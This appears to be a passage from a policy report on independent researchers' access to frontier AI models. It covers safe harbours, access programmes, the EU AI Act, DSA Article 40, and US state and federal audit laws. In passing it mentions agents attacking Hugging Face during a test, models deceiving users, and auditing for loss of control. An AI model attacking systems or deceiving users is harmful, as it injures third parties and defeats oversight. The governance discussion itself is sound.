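OpenAI was the first to act, extending its existing legal protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Largely the same researchers wrote the proposal and assessed companies against it, but the companies' policies were public, so anyone could check them.

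In January 2026, HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. It covers most of the legal half of the proposal but almost none of the technical half.

| Proposal of 2024 | HackerOne's statement of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No lawsuits over good-faith research | Included, with a promise not to report the researcher |
| An exemption from terms of service that forbid the research | Included, "on a limited basis" |
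| Support if someone else sues | Included, if the researcher asks |
| The company is not the sole judge of good faith | Not included |
| No account bans for good-faith research | Not included |
| Independent review of applications, and a way to appeal against bans | Not included |

An exemption from the terms would make a ban harder to justify, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep an account open. A researcher protected only by this statement could lose access halfway through a project and have nobody to appeal to. The protection covers only research reported to the company while its programme is active, so somebody who published without reporting might not qualify.

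Companies that adopt the statement can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. When the statement launched, CyberScoop contrasted it with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic kept over their own programmes.

Anthropic runs its security bug bounty through HackerOne. One version of the bounty's policy was far from the 2024 proposal because it reserved to Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over whether someone was acting in good faith, though Anthropic would generally presume so if they followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues had objected to the same wording two years before HackerOne's statement. The bounty also excluded jailbreaks, so under the November usage policy, researchers who want to jailbreak Claude still have to ask Anthropic first, and it can refuse.

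A broad promise could also protect careless testers. If a careless tester's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital should still be able to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended safe harbours that apply only to people who follow established good practice and that leave victims a remedy. Careful academics could easily accept those conditions if someone wrote down what good practice was.

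### Reporting a flaw

Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems by email from any user, and pays for reports of some flaws in the classifiers that guard its models. But its policy forbids users to look for jailbreaks without permission, so a researcher who reports one has to admit to breaking the rules, unless they found it by accident.

Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed over whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish the prompts they had used. The chance of getting any reply varied greatly between companies.

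A common report form would remove some of this confusion. To reproduce the problem, the company needs the exact model and date, the prompts and settings, and the number of attempts and successes. It also helps to know who could be harmed and whether the researcher has tried the same attack on other models. Attacks often work on several companies' products, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. If all the affected companies received the same report and deadline, none of them would first learn about the flaw from the press.

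Under its disclosure policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw without notice from the company. It also supports their right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", according to CyberScoop. That is reasonable if the delay is short, but the usual 90 days is long for AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November, so a researcher who waited three months might publish a warning about a model that many customers had already stopped using. A shorter deadline would make sense for flaws that a company can fix by adjusting a filter, with more time for those that require retraining.

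### Who gets into the access programmes?

Researchers who want permission or free use of a model can apply to the developer. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found some kind of researcher access programme at four of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had none. The programmes offered benefits such as subsidised credits for running a model, but the companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected.

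OpenAI also selects applicants for a network of outside testers, then commissions the work and assigns it to members. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, which is enough for a doctor to try some medical questions but not for a serious study. Academics can apply to a separate programme for research on safety and misuse.

Anthropic's model safety bounty was at first invitation-only and meant for experienced jailbreakers, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic's newer Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let approved users work with adjusted safeguards. These programs seem mainly meant for people who want to use Claude in security or biology, but they could also help a safety researcher whose questions keep triggering the filters.

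Companies have a good reason to check who is asking for fewer safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked people using Claude for possible bioweapon research. Tom's Guide called them researchers in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A job at a laboratory doesn't prove good intentions, and someone with bad intentions could do great damage with a model that gives detailed help with viruses. Staff also have limited time to read applications.

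Critics reply that a company that vets researchers also chooses its own examiners. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes, and that people without connections might never hear back. They thought a backlog of applications could explain part of this. Even an honest company might prefer applicants who share its view of which risks matter, and an applicant who hopes to be accepted again has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

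A company should know who is using a version of its model without biological safeguards. It has much less reason to vet people who want to test a product that anyone can already buy. Requiring permission for those tests mostly stops people who follow rules, since criminals will try to jailbreak the product even if the terms prohibit it.

For the more dangerous kinds of access, a company could check applicants' identity and security while a university or public body judged the scientific merit of their proposals. The company could also publish how many people applied, how many it accepted, why it rejected the rest, and what the accepted applicants later published. This information would show whether the company ever gives its critics access.

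### Open-weight models as a substitute

Many researchers avoid these problems by studying models whose weights anyone can download. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported from their own experience that most outside testing focused on Meta's models, such as Llama 2, and OpenAI's, such as ChatGPT. Researchers chose Llama because they could run it on their own machines without risking account suspension. ChatGPT was popular because it was capable and widely used, and because OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules.

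Researchers studying a model's internals had hardly any choice but to use an open one, as Bucknall and Trager's sample of papers showed. An open model also stays the same for as long as the researcher keeps the file, so another team can repeat the experiment years later. But open weights sometimes come with conditions. Llama 2's licence would end a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

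Researchers therefore have to choose between studying the products that affect the most people and studying models they can examine properly. How much this matters depends on their research question.

Attacks developed on open models often work on closed ones, as some did on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A researcher can check whether an attack carries over by trying it on the closed model, but Claude's usage policy forbids this without permission.

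Methods also carry over, but they need testing on each new model. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on open models did much worse on unfamiliar types of lie, even within the same model, so a detector trained on Llama might not work on GPT-6 Astra. Open-model work still gives evaluators with deeper access methods to try.

Of the findings from open models, measurements of how often a model misbehaves apply least to closed models. If an open model deceives its users in 5% of trials, researchers can infer almost nothing about the rate for a closed model with different training data, safety training and filters. An outside researcher can estimate the closed model's rate by testing it through an ordinary account, but can't examine its internal activity to check whether it recognised the test.

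## What does the law require?

The main AI laws in the EU and the United States require developers to publish certain documents, report to regulators and, in a few cases, open their records to an evaluator or auditor. They don't give outside researchers a right to examine a closed model, so most researchers benefit only from the documents that developers publish.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

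The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to test their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act itself lets a provider do all the testing in-house.

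Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and following the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

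Evaluators must also get adequate access, information and time. The information can include the system prompt, training data and earlier test results, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time. The code is much less clear about how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and they based their three Access Levels on those phrases.

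The code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, it must justify the omission in a report to the AI Office.

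The first exception makes sense for minor updates, but it lets the company make the initial judgement that its model is safe enough to need no outside check. The second could become important if evaluators remain scarce. A company that offered poor terms might attract no qualified evaluators, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms as well as the advertisement.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. They also promise generally not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The promise not to retaliate goes further than HackerOne's safe harbour statement,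 which does not rule out account bans. But it covers evaluators a company admits, and an academic who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account may not count.

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

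Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to impose fines, demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require access to models for that testing. Later that month it sent formal requests for information, which show that it has begun to check compliance but not that it has found any breaches.

A researcher can't sue a provider under the Act for refusing access. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint with the AI Office about the model's provider, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a systemic risk. Other researchers can send the office their evidence, but they can't require it to act.

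### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone further with social media. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health, or assess what the platforms are doing about them.

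Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also explain why they need the data, show that they can keep it secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. The coordinator for the country where the platform is based has 80 working days (about four months) to decide whether to formally ask the platform for the data.

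The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The coordinator makes the final decision.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, whereas a regulator decides under Article 40. A company that cites trade secrets under Article 40 must still offer an alternative. Article 40 also lets the researchers choose the question, so a platform can't steer them toward subjects on which it expects to do well.

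This procedure became available only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The first enforcement concerned a less demanding part of Article 40, which lets researchers collect public data without full vetting. In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made even this access too difficult. In December, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

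Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2025, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International obtained an interim order from a Berlin court requiring X to provide data about the German election. X contested the order, and the dispute continued until after the election. A right to data is much less useful if a company can delay access until the data no longer matters, and AI models can go out of date almost as quickly as election data.

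Article 40 does not cover AI models as such. A version for AI developers could use the same application process, but it would need stronger security, because a model without safeguards is much more dangerous than a set of old posts. At first, it would work best for records that researchers could read on the developer's premises, such as incident logs or test transcripts.

### California and New York

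California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

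The law does not require outside evaluation. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but it could report that none took part in testing a particular model. Even that report is useful, because readers would otherwise have to guess whether silence meant that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

SB 53 can also make a voluntary promise enforceable, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework promised an outside evaluator at least 20 business days to test every new model, California could penalise the company for allowing only five. But a promise to use evaluators "as appropriate", like the one in Anthropic's framework, gives the state little to enforce. Companies therefore take on more legal risk by writing precise promises than vague ones.

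Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. This duty is meant to warn the state about loss of control, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it was not triggered by the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The definition of an incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, whereas the agents were taking part in a test and injured nobody.

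New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. Like California's law, the Act puts the heaviest duties, including publishing and following a framework, on large frontier developers (Davis Polk, 2026). These developers will also have to file ownership information with the state.

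New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, which would have helped outside auditors more than any other provision. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

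### The Illinois audit requirement

The law that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 kept a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. The tech industry lobbied hard against the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

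The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer's auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result.

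The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, which mostly means publishing a framework and keeping to it. If the framework sets a dangerously high threshold for biological risk, a company that respects the threshold could still pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departures from the rules. These checks would catch a company that skipped a promised test, but might not reveal that a test was too easy.

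The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify each redaction. State officials are entitled to see only the redacted report, so they may struggle to tell whether the developer removed too much.

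The Illinois act also lets a developer meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a system card. The card, otherwise voluntary, then becomes a legal document too. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Under that rule, Anthropic's inaccurate sentence about its employee survey would raise the questions of whether the error was material and whether it was reasonable to count a missing answer as a no.

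The act also protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues. This protection would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Legislators who want evaluators to learn from employees could extend it to reports made to approved evaluators who are bound to keep what they hear confidential.

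Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act states that it gives nobody else a right to sue over violations. Members of the public, including academic researchers, will be able to report a critical safety incident, but the state has to review only the reports that developers submit.

### The FRONTIER Act

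Congress is considering a stronger version of the audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's last action as referral to two House committees that day, so none of its requirements is law.

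The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would subject larger developers to more scrutiny. A large frontier developer, defined as one that over three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

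Unlike the Illinois auditors, these organisations would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. They would have timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would cover models that a company uses only internally. They would report at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop using the model.

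The standard they would apply is difficult to use. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed the expected damage from a catastrophe. If a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If another assessor puts the chance at 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Evaluators can't yet reliably tell 1% from 10% for a risk like loss of control, so the result would depend heavily on which organisation a company hired.

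Under the bill, assessors could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. They would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That immunity might encourage capable organisations to take on the work, but it would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for doing it badly.

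Several provisions address problems that evaluators have had with voluntary agreements:

- Assessors would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to the official version first.
- They would have to describe any significant limits on their access.
- The developer could redact the public version only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and security, and would have to justify each cut.
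- Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Commerce Department to review it, and the department could read the full text before deciding.

The last provision offers something like independent review, but neither the assessor nor the public could request it, so readers would depend on an official to notice that something important was missing. The reports held by the government would also be exempt from freedom of information requests.

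The bill would also forbid developers from knowingly giving a "false impression" in their transparency reports. This could cover a statement that was misleading but literally consistent with the evidence, like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". If a transparency report included such a statement, the developer might have to show that it acted in good faith and that its wording was reasonable.

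Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face might have qualified. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it doesn't cover agents that misbehave during a test and later stop.

Breaking the reporting or audit rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Federal prosecutors and participating state attorneys general could bring these cases, but researchers could not. A single violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million in the EU (3% of turnover) and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Defying an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who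 did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

### Would the federal bill replace state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would probably displace most of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though the word "new" makes its effect on laws already in force debatable. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

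The ban would also cover any state law requiring developers to give outsiders access to models, weights, training data or test results to assess catastrophic risks. A state could not create its own version of Article 40 for safety researchers, even if Congress never did. This is a serious drawback, because the federal bill gives access only to auditors and licensed organisations that developers hire.

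The bill could also leave a gap in coverage. It does not delay its ban on state rules, but developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. Congress could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

The sponsors first released a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, and that a safety group complained the plan did too little. The July bill has no such time limit, but it defines more precisely which subjects states may not regulate. It also requires the licensed assessors only for very large developers, whereas the June draft required them for all large ones.

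A rival Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would give the government a more direct role by requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in autumn 2025. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece, warned that the fight over state laws could prevent federal legislation altogether. The Senate had already voted on the issue in July 2025, when it removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill by 99 to 1.

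The White House wants fewer state rules but has been sceptical of strict federal ones, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, including a June 2026 framework for sharing models with the government before release, and the later White House Accord.

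### The comparison with financial auditing

People who want audits of AI companies often point to financial auditing, where the law gives auditors much stronger powers. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can inspect a company's accounts at any time and require its staff to explain them. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on an important point can go to prison for up to two years.

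| Law | Who must disclose, and to whom | Is an outside check required? | Start date | Maximum penalty | Can an outside researcher enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, under the code, to evaluators | Under the code, with two exceptions | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
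| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large platforms and search engines, to vetted researchers | Researchers can start their own studies | October 2025 for internal data | 6% of worldwide turnover | Mainly through a regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, to the public and the state | No | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the public and the state | No | January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
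| Illinois act | Large frontier developers, to the public, the state and an auditor | Annual audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Large frontier developers, to the public, the federal government and auditors | Annual audit, plus licensed assessors for very large developers | Audits at least a year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day for breaking reporting or audit rules; $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful, for defying an emergency order | No |
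| UK financial auditing | Companies, to their auditor | Annual audit, with exemptions for small companies | Long established | Two years in prison for misleading an auditor | No, but the auditor has a legal right to information |

A UK financial auditor doesn't have to negotiate for access, and shareholders normally appoint the auditor, even if managers recommend a candidate. METR, by comparison, is at Anthropic by invitation. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act would move AI auditing closer to financial auditing, but the developer would still choose the auditor.

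In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act would give much of this job to the Commerce Department. That arrangement would be quicker to set up but more exposed to political pressure.

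The comparison with financial auditing is limited because AI auditors have no detailed rules for judging whether a model could escape human control. Accountants have such rules for deciding whether a company has reported its revenue correctly, and two competent auditors will usually agree. Giving AI auditors a legal right to information would not supply the missing rules.

A financial auditor can also check a company's claims with outsiders, for example by asking a bank whether the company has the $10 million it reports. But nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model comes from its developer. A cloud provider might confirm how much computing power the developer bought, but nobody outside the company can confirm that a list of safety incidents is complete. Penalties for lying to AI auditors may therefore matter even more than in finance, yet neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER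 Act makes such lying punishable by prison.

Financial audits mostly cover a year that has already ended, whereas an AI auditor has to judge what a model might do next. An annual report could be out of date within weeks if the developer releases a new model or changes its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day updates come close to this, but Illinois's annual audit does not.

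Financial auditing also offers little to researchers who aren't auditors. Accounting professors don't share an audit firm's right to inspect a company's books, but they can still do useful research because listed companies publish detailed accounts in a standard form every year. AI developers publish nothing that is as easy to compare across companies, so a law that gave auditors access without changing public reporting would help only a small part of the field. Independent academics would gain more from a right like Article 40.
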